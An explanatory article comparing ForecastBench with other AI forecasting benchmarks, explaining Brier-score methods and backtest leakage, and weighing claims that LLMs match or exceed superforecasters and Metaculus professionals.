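# ForecastBench compared with other AI forecasting benchmarks and superhuman-forecaster claims

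## How forecasts are scored, and what ForecastBench measures

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, such as a 70% chance that a central bank will cut its interest rate by June. A single forecast like this can't be judged right or wrong, but comparing a few hundred of them with what happened shows how good the forecaster is. Researchers now test large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in the same way, and several groups have said that AI forecasts as well as the best people, or better. ForecastBench, a public benchmark that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) launched in 2024, is one of the main attempts to check whether that is true.

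ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The term comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, a co-author of ForecastBench, whose Good Judgment Project won a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Other studies use a crowd forecast, which combines many people's forecasts, usually by taking the median. Prediction markets also combine many people's judgments. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. Crowds are hard to beat because their members' errors partly cancel out.

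Tests of AI forecasters come in two forms. In a live test, researchers collect the forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. In a backtest, the questions have already resolved, and researchers try to keep later information away from the AI. Backtests are quick, but facts from after the forecast date can leak in through the model's training or its search results. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), who introduced the benchmark in *ForecastBench*, gave this risk as a reason for using only live questions. They noted that published training cut-offs are estimates, that later rounds of training can add newer facts, and that developers profit from good scores. The drawback of a live benchmark is that AI systems tested in 2026 face different questions from the people tested in 2024, and most of the argument about ForecastBench stems from this difference.

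### Scoring a probability

The standard measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability *f* and the outcome *o*, (*f* − *o*)², averaged over questions. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happened and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it did not. Answering 50% to every question yields a score of 0.25.

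The score is strictly proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe. If the true chance of an event is *p*, the expected score of a forecast *f* is *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*², which is lowest when *f* equals *p*. With a true chance of 70%, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, while a forecast of 100% has an expected score of 0.30.

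Plain Brier scores only allow a fair comparison between forecasters who answered the same questions. One ForecastBench question was whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030, and a forecaster who gets many questions that easy will look skilled. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) announced FRI's remedy, the difficulty-adjusted Brier score, which subtracts from each score an estimate of how hard the question was. For a question from a prediction market, the estimate is the market's own Brier score, so the adjusted score is the difference between the forecaster's score and the market's. Questions built from data series have no market, so FRI estimates their difficulty with a statistical model in which each score is the sum of one term for the forecaster and one for the question. The model can compare two forecasters who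 had no questions in common by using other forecasters who answered some of each one's questions.

The adjustment works reasonably well in simulation. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an outside analysis of the benchmark's code and data, FRI tested the method on simulated forecasters whose true ranking it knew. The adjusted score had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for the ordinary Brier score.

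Since March 2026 the leaderboard has shown results as a Brier Index, which *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, defines as (1 − √Brier score) × 100. Always answering 50% scores 50, perfect foresight scores 100, and a Brier score of 0.04 becomes 80. The index is not the percentage of correct answers. A forecaster who gave 51% to everything that happened and 49% to everything that didn't would be on the right side of 50% every time but score 51.

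FRI at first described the index as strictly proper, but withdrew the claim after readers objected. On a single question, the index reduces to the distance between forecast and outcome, which rewards forecasters for pushing every forecast to 0% or 100%. This distortion nearly disappears over hundreds of questions, and it doesn't affect the ranking because FRI takes the square root only after averaging.

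### How a round works

Every night ForecastBench's software updates a bank of questions from nine sources. People already forecast on four of them: the prediction markets Manifold and Polymarket, and the forecasting platforms Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. FRI calls questions from these four sources "market questions." A typical one asked whether US health authorities would report 10,000 or more cases of H5 bird flu before 2026.

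The other five sources are datasets: ACLED, which counts protests and armed conflict; the statistical collections DBnomics and FRED; Wikipedia; and Yahoo! Finance. For these sources, the software fills in a template to produce dataset questions, such as whether the Philippines will see more riots in the coming months than its average over the past year. Forecasters can be asked for up to eight forecasts on each dataset question, for dates from a week to ten years away, but only one on each market question.

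A round takes place every two weeks, on a timetable that Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, set out for entrants:

1. Ten days before forecasts are due, the software draws 250 market questions and 250 dataset questions. It also records the current market or platform probability for each market question, the "shown price" that forecasters later receive with it.
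2. At midnight UTC on the due date, FRI publishes the questions. Teams have until 23:59 that day to submit.
3. As questions resolve, the software updates the scores each night. It averages market and dataset questions separately, and the overall score is the mean of the two averages.
4. After 50 days a new entry joins the ranking. FRI's analysis found that a reliable estimate takes about that long.

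The waiting period reduces the effect of early luck, but the ranking still relies heavily on short-range forecasts because long-range questions take longer to resolve. A ten-year forecast made in 2024 will not count until 2034.

FRI keeps two main leaderboards. The baseline board tests unmodified LLMs without tools or access to market prices. On the tournament board, teams may use any LLM-based method, such as web search, extra training, or combining several models' answers. The claims about superforecasters concern the tournament board. A separate preliminary board ranks new entrants after about ten days, using only dataset questions.

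### The human round of July 2024

FRI has published results from one round with human forecasters. It used 200 questions, 100 of each kind, drawn from the larger set given to AI models. Thirty-nine superforecasters took part over nine days, and each began by answering 20 random questions alone. About halfway through, the organisers opened a group stage in which participants could see and discuss one another's forecasts and reasons, and answer more questions. Each question received at least three superforecaster forecasts, and eight on average. FRI also surveyed 500 members of the public, who each answered 20 questions in an hour, which gave about 49 answers per question.

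Karger and colleagues scored the median of each group as if it were a single forecaster. The "Superforecasters" entry on the leaderboard still uses the medians from this one exercise. As Dominus notes, the participants could also see the price shown on market questions, which gave them an estimate to start from.

### Results, 2024 to 2026

The first comparison was the cleanest because people and models answered the same 200 questions in the same round. Superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096, the public 0.121, and the best of 17 LLMs, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.122. If superforecasters and Claude were equally accurate, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times (p < 0.001). Claude was shown market prices, and the best model without them scored 0.136.

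The models did even worse on combination questions, which pair two ordinary questions and ask for the probability of each of the four possible joint outcomes. A good forecast must account for links between events, such as a recession and a stock-market record. Scores should fall when these questions are added, since giving each outcome 25% earns 0.1875. The superforecasters' score did fall, to 0.076, but Claude's rose to 0.131, and the best model on the wider set, OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored 0.130. The human forecasters weren't asked the combination questions. Karger and colleagues instead multiplied their separate forecasts together as though the events were independent. This shortcut puts the humans at a disadvantage, but they still won by a wide margin. By late 2025, rounds contained only the 500 ordinary questions, so the later results don't measure this weakness.

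In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported scores of 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for the superforecasters, this time adjusted for question difficulty. The public's median forecast had fallen to 22nd place, from second behind the superforecasters a year earlier. The best models were improving by about 0.016 points a year. A linear extrapolation had them matching the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. However, GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had answered no questions in common, and GPT-4.5's score on market questions depended heavily on repeating the market price it was shown.

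A reader of the copy that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) posted on the Effective Altruism Forum raised a different objection, that FRI was comparing one model with a crowd's median, which usually beats the crowd's individual members. That was a fair complaint about GPT-4.5, but it has less force against the systems that came next, which pool forecasts themselves. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, described the two best outside entries in January 2026. The AI company xAI gave a preview of its Grok 4.20 model search tools and averaged eight of its forecasts. The forecasting company Cassi AI built a longer pipeline that breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for recent material, collects forecasts from several models and has another LLM weigh their reasoning. If the result is far from the market price, an LLM reviews it.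 The two entries tied for second place, 0.017 points behind the superforecasters.

By March 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had moved its projected date for parity back to May 2027. In July, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that an updated version of Cassi's system was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, with a p-value of 0.41. This means that if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large about 41% of the time. Two xAI entries (p = 0.16 and 0.15) and one from Google DeepMind (p = 0.14) also did not differ significantly from the superforecasters. The result came earlier than any of FRI's central projections, though within their error margins, and being statistically indistinguishable is an easier standard to meet than the crossing of trend lines that those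 projections describe.

Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI had done before. FRI gave this result special weight because dataset questions favour a system that can look up figures and work out base rates, whereas market questions often concern one-off events that call for judgment. The system's lead was small, at 76.6 index points to 75.6 on the 11 August leaderboard, which Dominus analysed. In difficulty-adjusted Brier scores, Cassi's system beat the market by 0.0220 (95% interval 0.0055 to 0.0403) and the superforecasters beat the market by 0.0173 (0.0016 to 0.0354). The two intervals mostly overlap. The superforecasters' result is based on the 57 market questions from 2024 that had resolved by that date.

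FRI gave most of the necessary warnings itself. It had last collected superforecasts in 2024, and the statistical link between those forecasts and current results "grows less reliable over time". Results could change as more questions resolve. Many of the confidence intervals overlapped substantially, so the evidence was more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. FRI added that the benchmark could still measure progress, since the superforecasters' score is not an upper limit for AI systems.

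### Why index values from different dates do not compare

The superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although none of their forecasts had changed. Dominus traced the drop to the way FRI converts adjusted scores into index points. The conversion takes a square root, but a forecaster who beats the market has a negative adjusted score, so FRI first adds back the average difficulty of all the market questions in the pool. In August that average was 0.0769. Adding the superforecasters' −0.0173 gives 0.0596, whose square root is 0.244, and the resulting index is 75.6. In April the pool was easier, with an average of about 0.056, so the same −0.0173 produced an index of 80.3.

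Scores are comparable only when they come from the same day's leaderboard. On the August leaderboard, the AI Cassi scored 76.6, one point ahead of the superforecasters. Comparing that score with the superforecasters' 80.3 from April would wrongly suggest that Cassi trailed by almost four points.

### The dispute over the 2024 baseline

The sharpest criticism of the July announcement came from Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's project and sells its superforecasters' services to governments and businesses. Its main objection, in *Not So Fast*, was that FRI was measuring constantly improving AI systems against a single human exercise from two years earlier. Good Judgment has a commercial stake in the comparison, but the objection is sound, and FRI concedes much of it in its own caveats.

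Using an old baseline isn't unfair in itself, and matching what superforecasters did in 2024 is a concrete achievement. But newer systems answer different questions, so the result depends on the difficulty adjustment. It also doesn't show how well superforecasters would do today, perhaps with AI tools of their own. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, from April 2026, pointed out that AI developers now know the templates and data sources behind the dataset questions and can prepare for them, which the superforecasters of 2024 could not.

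Good Judgment also criticized the human round itself. In April it wrote that the superforecasters "did not work in teams", and in July that they had worked "largely alone". Neither statement fits well with the group stage that Karger and colleagues describe. Its point about numbers is stronger. Even a basic Good Judgment commission puts 16 or more superforecasters on a question, lets them update as news arrives and combines their forecasts by more elaborate methods. A median of about eight people who forecast once probably understates what such a team can do, though nobody has measured by how much on ForecastBench's questions. The company also cited contests on Metaculus, where it said the platform's paid professionals led AI "by a large margin", but *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a statistically insignificant lead of 0.26 points per question.

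Superforecasters had voiced similar doubts before the July result. In an FRI survey from February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028, sooner than the median expert (2030) or member of the public (2033). But Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that some of them thought an early win would mean little. One argued that with enough attempts, some system would beat the baseline by chance. This argument has some merit, since the benchmark had scored more than 500 entries by August 2026. But luck is a less likely explanation for Cassi's result than for a newcomer's, because an earlier version of its system was already near the top in January.

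To address the problem of the old baseline, FRI has used a difficulty adjustment since 2025 and has announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, along with revised dataset questions. Good Judgment expects little from repeating the same design. It would prefer an open contest in which people and AI update their forecasts over time, on questions that decision-makers propose.

No results from the new round had appeared by early December 2026, so the July announcement was still FRI's latest published assessment. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), a 19 November blog post that drew on conversations with FRI staff, cited the announcement as evidence that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top human performance. FRI's own wording supports only the claim that they equal it.

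## The 2024 studies that claimed human-level or superhuman forecasting

In autumn 2023, *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities* (Schoenegger and Park, 2023) reported on OpenAI's GPT-4 in a live Metaculus tournament. GPT-4 did worse than the crowd, scoring 0.20 to the crowd's 0.07 on 23 questions, and was not significantly better than answering 50% every time. Within a year, three research teams reported that LLMs had come close to human forecasters, matched them or become superhuman. All three compared LLMs with a crowd forecast rather than with superforecasters.

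### Halawi and colleagues: searching before forecasting

In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), Halawi, Zhang and colleagues first tested 14 LLMs without access to news. Most scored about 0.25 or worse. The best, a version of GPT-4, scored 0.208, compared with 0.149 for the human crowd. The models seemed to need recent information, so the team built a system that retrieves news, reasons about it and combines several forecasts.

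An LLM splits the question into sub-questions and turns them into search queries for two news services. It discards articles that look irrelevant, summarises the rest and passes on the 15 most relevant summaries. GPT-4 then makes three forecasts, following instructions to restate the question, argue for and against the event, weigh the arguments and check the result against base rates. Three more forecasts come from a version of GPT-4 that the team fine-tuned, or trained further, on examples of the task. The final answer is a trimmed mean of all six, an average that reduces the influence of extreme values.

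To get examples for training GPT-4, Halawi and colleagues generated many answers to each of several thousand older questions and kept those that scored better than the crowd. Selecting answers this way can teach overconfidence, because a forecast of 95% beats a crowd's 70% whenever the event happens. They therefore dropped any answer more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's forecast and averaged the rest with it, so the model also learned to stay near the human crowd. About 13,000 of 74,000 answers passed, and the team used the latest 6,000 for training.

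The backtest used 914 yes-or-no questions from five forecasting platforms, all published after the models' reported training cut-offs. The system forecast each question as of up to five past dates, using only news from before each date. It scored 0.179 to the crowd's 0.149. It scored 0.186 without fine-tuning and 0.206 without either fine-tuning or news, so the news search contributed more than fine-tuning.

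Halawi and colleagues wrote that their system came close to the crowd on average and "in some settings surpasses it". On a separate set of questions, the system had done relatively well when the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, the question had opened recently, and the search found at least five relevant articles. Only 22% of test forecasts met all three conditions, and on these the system had a Brier score of 0.240 to the crowd's 0.247 (lower is better). Choosing the conditions on one set of questions and testing them on another is sound practice. But both scores are close to 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%, so neither the system nor the crowd did much better than chance on these questions. The selection rule also requires an existing crowd forecast.

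Averaging the crowd's forecasts with the system's, weighted four to one in the crowd's favor, gave a score of 0.146 on the full test. That is better than either alone, though the gain over the crowd is only about one standard error.

FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, reviewed this paper and three others in *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* (2024). It declared a conflict of interest because much of its work would be obsolete if simple LLM-based programs could forecast at a superhuman level. It rated Halawi and colleagues' paper by far the best of the four but thought the title misleading. Citing the paper's own numbers, it fairly objected that the team had called beating the 50% baseline by more than 0.02 a "large margin", yet treated trailing the crowd by 0.03 as near human level.

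Three of the four authors, Danny Halawi, Fred Zhang and Chen Yueh-Han, later built ForecastBench with Karger and colleagues, this time using only unresolved questions.

### The silicon crowd

In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) put 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament to 12 LLMs, asked each model three times, and took the median of all the answers. The team included Tetlock, who also worked on ForecastBench. They compared the LLM median with the median Metaculus forecast at about the same time, usually within two days of a question's opening. The tournament had 925 participants, but they chose which questions to answer, so fewer people forecast each one. The models answered before the questions resolved, so the outcomes could not have leaked to them.

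The LLM median scored 0.20 and the human median 0.19, with a p-value of 0.85. Schoenegger and colleagues concluded that LLM crowds can rival human ones. But a high p-value means only that the study did not detect a difference, and with 31 questions it could hardly have detected one. The published means and standard deviations imply a 95% interval for the gap from about 0.07 in the LLMs' favour to about 0.09 in the humans' favour. The study could not have detected a gap of 0.025, the margin by which superforecasters beat the public in the first ForecastBench round.

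Because failing to find a difference does not establish equality, Schoenegger and colleagues added a test for equality that they had not planned in advance. They set the margin within which two scores count as equal at 0.081, which they noted was quite wide. FutureSearch pointed out that with this margin the human crowd, which scored 0.19, would also count as equal to someone who answers 50% to everything and scores 0.25.

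It isn't clear that pooling the models helped, either. GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, better than the median of all 12 models and better than the human crowd, although with so few questions these differences were not significant. The models also leaned towards "yes", with an average forecast of 57%, while 45% of the events happened.

The results also depend on which human forecasts the LLMs are compared with. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports that an LLM crowd was much less accurate than prediction-market prices, and argues that this is compatible with the 2024 result. In the 2024 study, the LLMs matched a panel of people who had each given a judgment at about the same time, which is roughly how an LLM crowd works. Market traders specialise, bet repeatedly and react to news and to one another.

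In a second study on the same 31 questions, Schoenegger and colleagues had GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 make forecasts, then showed them the human median forecast and invited them to revise. GPT-4's score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. Averaging each model's first forecast with the human median did significantly better than the model's own revision, scoring 0.13 for GPT-4 and 0.14 for Claude 2. Scores from models that have seen a crowd forecast or market price are therefore poor evidence of how well those models forecast alone.

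### FiveThirtyNine and the word "superhuman"

The boldest claim came in September 2024 from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US nonprofit directed by Dan Hendrycks. In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) announced FiveThirtyNine, a public bot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The bot searches for news and opinion articles, summarises the facts, and lists and weighs reasons for and against the event. It then corrects for the media's bias toward negative and sensational news, and checks its first probability before giving a final one. It had no forecasting-specific training.

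The evidence was a backtest on 177 Metaculus questions, in which the bot had an accuracy of 87.7% and the Metaculus crowd 87.0%. According to The Decoder's *CAIS claims their AI forecaster "FiveThirtyNine" beats human experts*, Hendrycks inferred that AI forecasters "will soon automate most prediction markets". The announcement's central argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Crowds of experienced forecasters are, for the most part, superhuman.
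2. FiveThirtyNine forecasts about as well as such crowds.
3. So FiveThirtyNine is superhuman.

The first premise has some support. Halawi and colleagues cite a Metaculus analysis in which the whole crowd consistently beat groups of its 5 to 30 best members. But not all crowds are equally strong. In ForecastBench's human round, a few superforecasters beat a much larger crowd drawn from the public. Critics of FiveThirtyNine noted that its test apparently admitted questions with as few as 20 forecasters, who might not have kept their forecasts up to date. A reader of FutureSearch's critique made the opposite objection, that the crowd is an unfairly high bar because it is already superhuman. FutureSearch answered that a few keen individuals forecast at roughly the crowd's level. It proposed calling an AI superhuman only if it consistently beats the crowd on many randomly chosen questions from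 a good platform, and human-level if it matches the crowd. By that definition, even if the second premise were sound, FiveThirtyNine would be human-level, not superhuman.

The second premise is much weaker. Accuracy normally means the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, so forecasts of 51% and 99% count the same. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, accept accuracy as a sanity check but never as the main measure. On 177 questions, a lead of 0.7 percentage points amounts to about one question. FutureSearch added that the bot passed the crowd only after its forecasts were statistically adjusted, and asked whether the same adjustment would have helped the crowd as much.

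Halawi then ran the bot's published code on 324 other questions, all opened after November 2023. The bot's Brier score was 0.195 and the crowd's was 0.141. Halawi also found that GPT-4o had information about events after the October 2023 cut-off that CAIS had relied on. These included Mike Johnson becoming Speaker of the US House of Representatives at the end of that month, which was the answer to one of the Metaculus questions. Halawi had developed an earlier system, and published the re-test only as a social media post. But the re-test was also a backtest with the same search method, so any leakage would probably have improved the bot's score. Even so, its score was 0.054 worse than the crowd's, which is strong evidence against the second premise.

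Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't mean much. A program that looked up the Metaculus forecast and repeated it would match the crowd exactly, and by this argument it would be superhuman. An LLM could plausibly do something similar, since Paleka and colleagues warn that LLMs can find human forecasts in their training data or search results.

Phan and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They wrote that "superhuman" meant around crowd level in accuracy, not better in every respect. They compared this to researchers calling image classifiers superhuman on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, even though doctored pictures can fool them. They conceded that the bot did poorly on very recent events, answered questions that made no sense and gave probabilities that were not always consistent. (One user got a 35% chance that Iran would possess a nuclear weapon before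 2030, and 30% for 2040.) Copies of the announcement posted on online forums were more cautiously worded, describing the bot as superhuman "in a similar sense" to crowds. The ImageNet comparison is a reasonable defence of the word only if the bot's test result is trustworthy.

One of the developers replied to the leakage criticism that the team had screened articles more rigorously than critics assumed, and the published code did check for tags showing when a page was last updated. FutureSearch corrected its critique, withdrawing a claim that CAIS had used five random forecasters as its reference instead of the Metaculus crowd. A member of the Metaculus team suggested that CAIS settle the matter more directly by entering the bot in the platform's live contest, with Metaculus paying for the computing.

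### How later information gets into a backtest

In October 2024, the Nobel committee announced that Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese organisation of atomic bomb survivors, had won the Peace Prize. When Paleka and colleagues searched for the group's name and limited the results to January to September 2024, the search engine returned a page dated 14 January that mentioned the prize. An AI forecasting the winner "as of September" could have read the answer there. Publishers often update a page without changing its date, and even an unchanged article may appear beside a sidebar of current headlines.

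FiveThirtyNine's search had the same weakness. One of the announcement's examples was whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. A critic searched Google for "Israel attack on Iran" with a date limit of 1 October 2023, and the first result was an article dated August 2022 that contained updates from April 2024. This shows that the date limit was unreliable, though it doesn't prove that the bot read that page.

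Filters can remove pages that plainly mention later events, and Paleka and colleagues credit CAIS with using one. Leaks through search ranking are harder to fix. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 ranked the city's virology institute prominently, probably because the pandemic had shaped how the search engine ranked pages about Wuhan. The selection of pages can therefore hint at later events even when every page predates them.

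The choice of questions can also reveal their answers. Halawi and colleagues used questions that had resolved by January 2024, including some with much later deadlines, such as whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. A question like that can resolve early only if the answer is yes, so a forecaster who knows it has resolved also knows the answer. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the dataset was of this kind.

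They argued that these faults make high scores hard to trust, which is enough to undermine a claim that depends on a lead of one question. They did not prove that any of the faults had inflated a published score.

### Stored web pages and the AIA Forecaster

One remedy is to save the relevant web pages when a question is written and let the AI search only those pages. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues did this in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (2026) for 1,417 questions from October 2025, with about 10,000 pages for each. Because the pages cannot change, researchers can rerun the test on new systems and detect differences as small as 0.004 in Brier score. The authors work at FutureSearch, so the company's commercial interest applies here too.

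Using a store of old pages does not remove what a model learned in training. Claude Opus 4.7, whose training cut-off is January 2026, appeared to use knowledge from after October 2025. Each set of stored questions therefore becomes less useful as newer models appear, and researchers have to keep collecting more.

The best-known later claim of parity from a backtest is in *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), which reported that a system from the investment firm Bridgewater equalled superforecasters on ForecastBench. The researchers ran the system in 2025 on questions from the human round of July 2024, after the outcomes were known, and did not use stored pages.

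The system has ten LLM agents search and forecast independently. A supervising agent identifies where they disagree and searches again to settle the disputed points. Because LLMs tend to hedge, a final step pushes the forecast away from 50% by multiplying its log-odds by √3, which turns 70% into about 81%. On the 498 items in this test, the system scored 0.1076 and the superforecasters 0.1110 (p = 0.15). On the 76 market questions alone, the superforecasters did slightly better, scoring 0.0740 to the system's 0.0753. Both had market prices, and without them the system scored 0.085 on those questions.

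Alur and colleagues addressed objections to earlier studies. In response to FutureSearch's point about statistical adjustments, they applied the same kind of correction to the superforecasters' forecasts. The system stayed ahead even when they chose the correction strength that suited the superforecasters best. They also checked 502 search records by hand and estimated that about 1.65% of all results contained later information. The LLM they used to flag leaks missed 9 of the 25 leaks in this sample. When they replaced the forecast with 50% on every question with five or more flags, the score of a simpler version of the system, without its last steps, went only from 0.1159 to 0.1166.

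These checks make it unlikely that obvious leaks explain the result, but they would not catch a biased search ranking. The system's lead over the superforecasters is only 0.0034, so a small undetected leak could account for it. The checks also cannot exclude leakage through training. The paper gives the training cut-off of its main model, OpenAI's o3, as October 2023 in one place and May 2024 in another. Both dates precede the questions, but o3 came out in April 2025, and Paleka and colleagues regard only a model's release date as a firm limit on what it could have learned. Alur and colleagues also compared search tools, ways of combining forecasts and statistical corrections on the same July 2024 questions that produced the headline result, so they could learn from the outcomes, while the superforecasters could not.

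Their own experiments show how a backtest can mislead. On a separate set of 1,610 prediction-market questions, an OpenAI model that they call OSS-120b scored 0.1076, apparently better than the market price at 0.1106. They then found that 17% of its news queries had returned information from after the forecast date, affecting 57% of the questions. The AIA Forecaster scored 0.1258 on this set, worse than the market.

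Alur and colleagues also ran a small live test in August 2025, in which leakage was impossible. On the 64 markets that closed in time, the system scored 0.1002 without seeing prices and the market scored 0.1111, a difference too small to be significant on so few questions. No superforecasters took part, so the claim of parity with them still depends on the backtest.

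## Metaculus's contests between AI bots and professional forecasters

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs contests between AI bots and professional forecasters. The contests are live, so outcomes can't leak to the AI as they can in a backtest. The professionals answer new questions alongside the bots, whereas ForecastBench's superforecaster median dates from 2024. The series began in 2024 as AI Benchmarking, and Metaculus relaunched it as FutureEval in February 2026. Metaculus pays the professionals, called Pro Forecasters, and chooses them for their strong records on its platform.

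### How a season works

A bot in these contests is one or more LLMs plus the software that searches for news, prompts the models and combines their answers. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the season from January to April 2026, which had 173 bots. Companies, students and hobbyists built 111 of them and competed for $50,000 in prizes. Metaculus ran the rest, mainly to compare LLMs with one another.

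A little over half were yes-or-no questions, such as whether OpenAI would file to list its shares before 15 March. Just under a third asked for a number, such as the average US petrol price in April, and forecasters gave a probability distribution over the possible values. The rest were multiple choice. All the questions resolved within a few months, and Good Judgment cautions that such short-term questions limit what anyone can conclude.

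The season had 297 scored questions. Ten Pros answered 99 of them, which Metaculus drew largely at random from each week's list. Metaculus then formed the bot team from the ten bots with the highest total scores on the other questions. Choosing bots by their scores on the Pros' questions would have selected them partly for luck on those questions and made the team look better than it was. The bots still have a small advantage because Metaculus chooses them by their results from the same season, while it chooses the Pros beforehand.

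Metaculus then treats each team as a single forecaster. It takes the median of the team's ten forecasts for yes-or-no questions, uses a similar method for multiple-choice questions, and averages the ten distributions for numeric questions.

### Unequal conditions

The Pros had three days for each question. They could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in the comments. Each bot had 90 minutes and worked alone. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots to prevent copying, whereas ForecastBench entrants can rely on the market price they are shown.

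These conditions favour the Pros less than they seem to. Bots need less time than people. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, estimates in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that an LLM can do research in half an hour that would take a person a week. The bots' 90 minutes also came at the end of the Pros' three days, so every bot could use the latest news, whereas a Pro who answered on the first day had to come back and update. Being able to discuss the questions does give the Pros an advantage, but nobody has measured how much.

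The Pros may also use AI. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a Metaculus review of its own results and other research, says that human forecasters, including Pros, now use LLMs. It cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo raised accuracy by 24 to 28%. The contest is therefore closer to a comparison of bots with people who use AI tools than with people who don't.

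### The head-to-head score

Metaculus compares the two teams on each question with the formula

100 × ln(*b* / *p*)

where *b* is the probability that the bot team gave to what actually happened and *p* is the probability that the Pros gave to it. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the Pros did better.

Suppose the bot team gives an event a 60% chance and the Pros give it 70%. If the event happens, the bot team scores 100 × ln(0.6 / 0.7), or about −15.4. If it doesn't, the bot team scores 100 × ln(0.4 / 0.3), or about +28.8, because it gave that outcome a 40% chance and the Pros gave it 30%. If the true chance of the event was 70%, the bot team's expected score is 0.7 × (−15.4) + 0.3 × 28.8, or about −2.2. The score varies from question to question by far more than the average difference between the teams, so measuring that difference takes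 many questions.

A season average of −20 means that the bot team typically gave the actual outcome about 82% of the probability that the Pros gave it, since *e* to the power −0.20 is 0.82. Confident mistakes lower the score sharply. A team that gave 1% to something that happened, when the other team gave it 50%, would score −391 on that question.

### Results by season

The table shows the bot team's average score for each season in which Metaculus compared it with the Pros. The intervals up to spring 2026 come from Metaculus. The summer interval was calculated from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports.

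| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6.0 |

The Pros won clearly in three of the first four seasons, and the bots showed no sign of catching up. Metaculus notes that the intervals were so wide that the true gap could have been about 15 points in all four seasons. The bots also competed in autumn 2025, but Metaculus's list of results has no comparison with Pros for that season.

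By spring 2026 the gap had shrunk by almost 19 points. Chance is unlikely to explain the change, since the intervals for Q2 2025 and spring 2026 don't overlap. The spring interval is also less than half as wide as the earlier ones, although there were only slightly more questions (99, up from 93). Scores vary less when two teams give similar probabilities, so the bots' forecasts had probably moved closer to the Pros' on individual questions as well as on average.

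Metaculus did not publish the spring analysis until September 2026. In July, Good Judgment cited a large lead for the Pros that was already out of date. It came from Metaculus's May review, which covered the four seasons up to mid-2025.

The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score, but the change could easily be due to chance (p = 0.784), and the summer result is less precise. An average of both seasons, weighted by precision, is about −1.0, with an interval from roughly −4.1 to 2.1. This interval excludes a gap like the one in 2025 but doesn't show which team is better, and Metaculus warned against calling the spring result a tie.

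The remaining uncertainty is large enough to matter. On events with a true chance of 70%, a team whose forecasts were always off by 15 percentage points would lose about 4.7 points per question to a team that always forecast 70%. The spring interval includes gaps slightly larger than that.

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. Spring's 99 questions gave a margin of about ±3.6 points, so a margin of ±1 would need about 1,300 questions (99 × 3.62²). At about 100 shared questions a season and three seasons a year, Metaculus would need more than four years to collect them, and the bots would change completely in that time. Measuring any one generation of bots that precisely would require the Pros to answer far more questions per season.

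### Who won which questions

In spring the Pros did better than the bots on 64% of the shared questions. If each team had an even chance of winning each question, a split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. But the bots won many of their questions by larger margins, which brought the average margin close to zero. Winning more often doesn't prove greater accuracy, because a team that makes bolder forecasts can win most questions by a little and lose the rest by a lot. The average score is the better measure because it reflects both how often a team wins and by how much.

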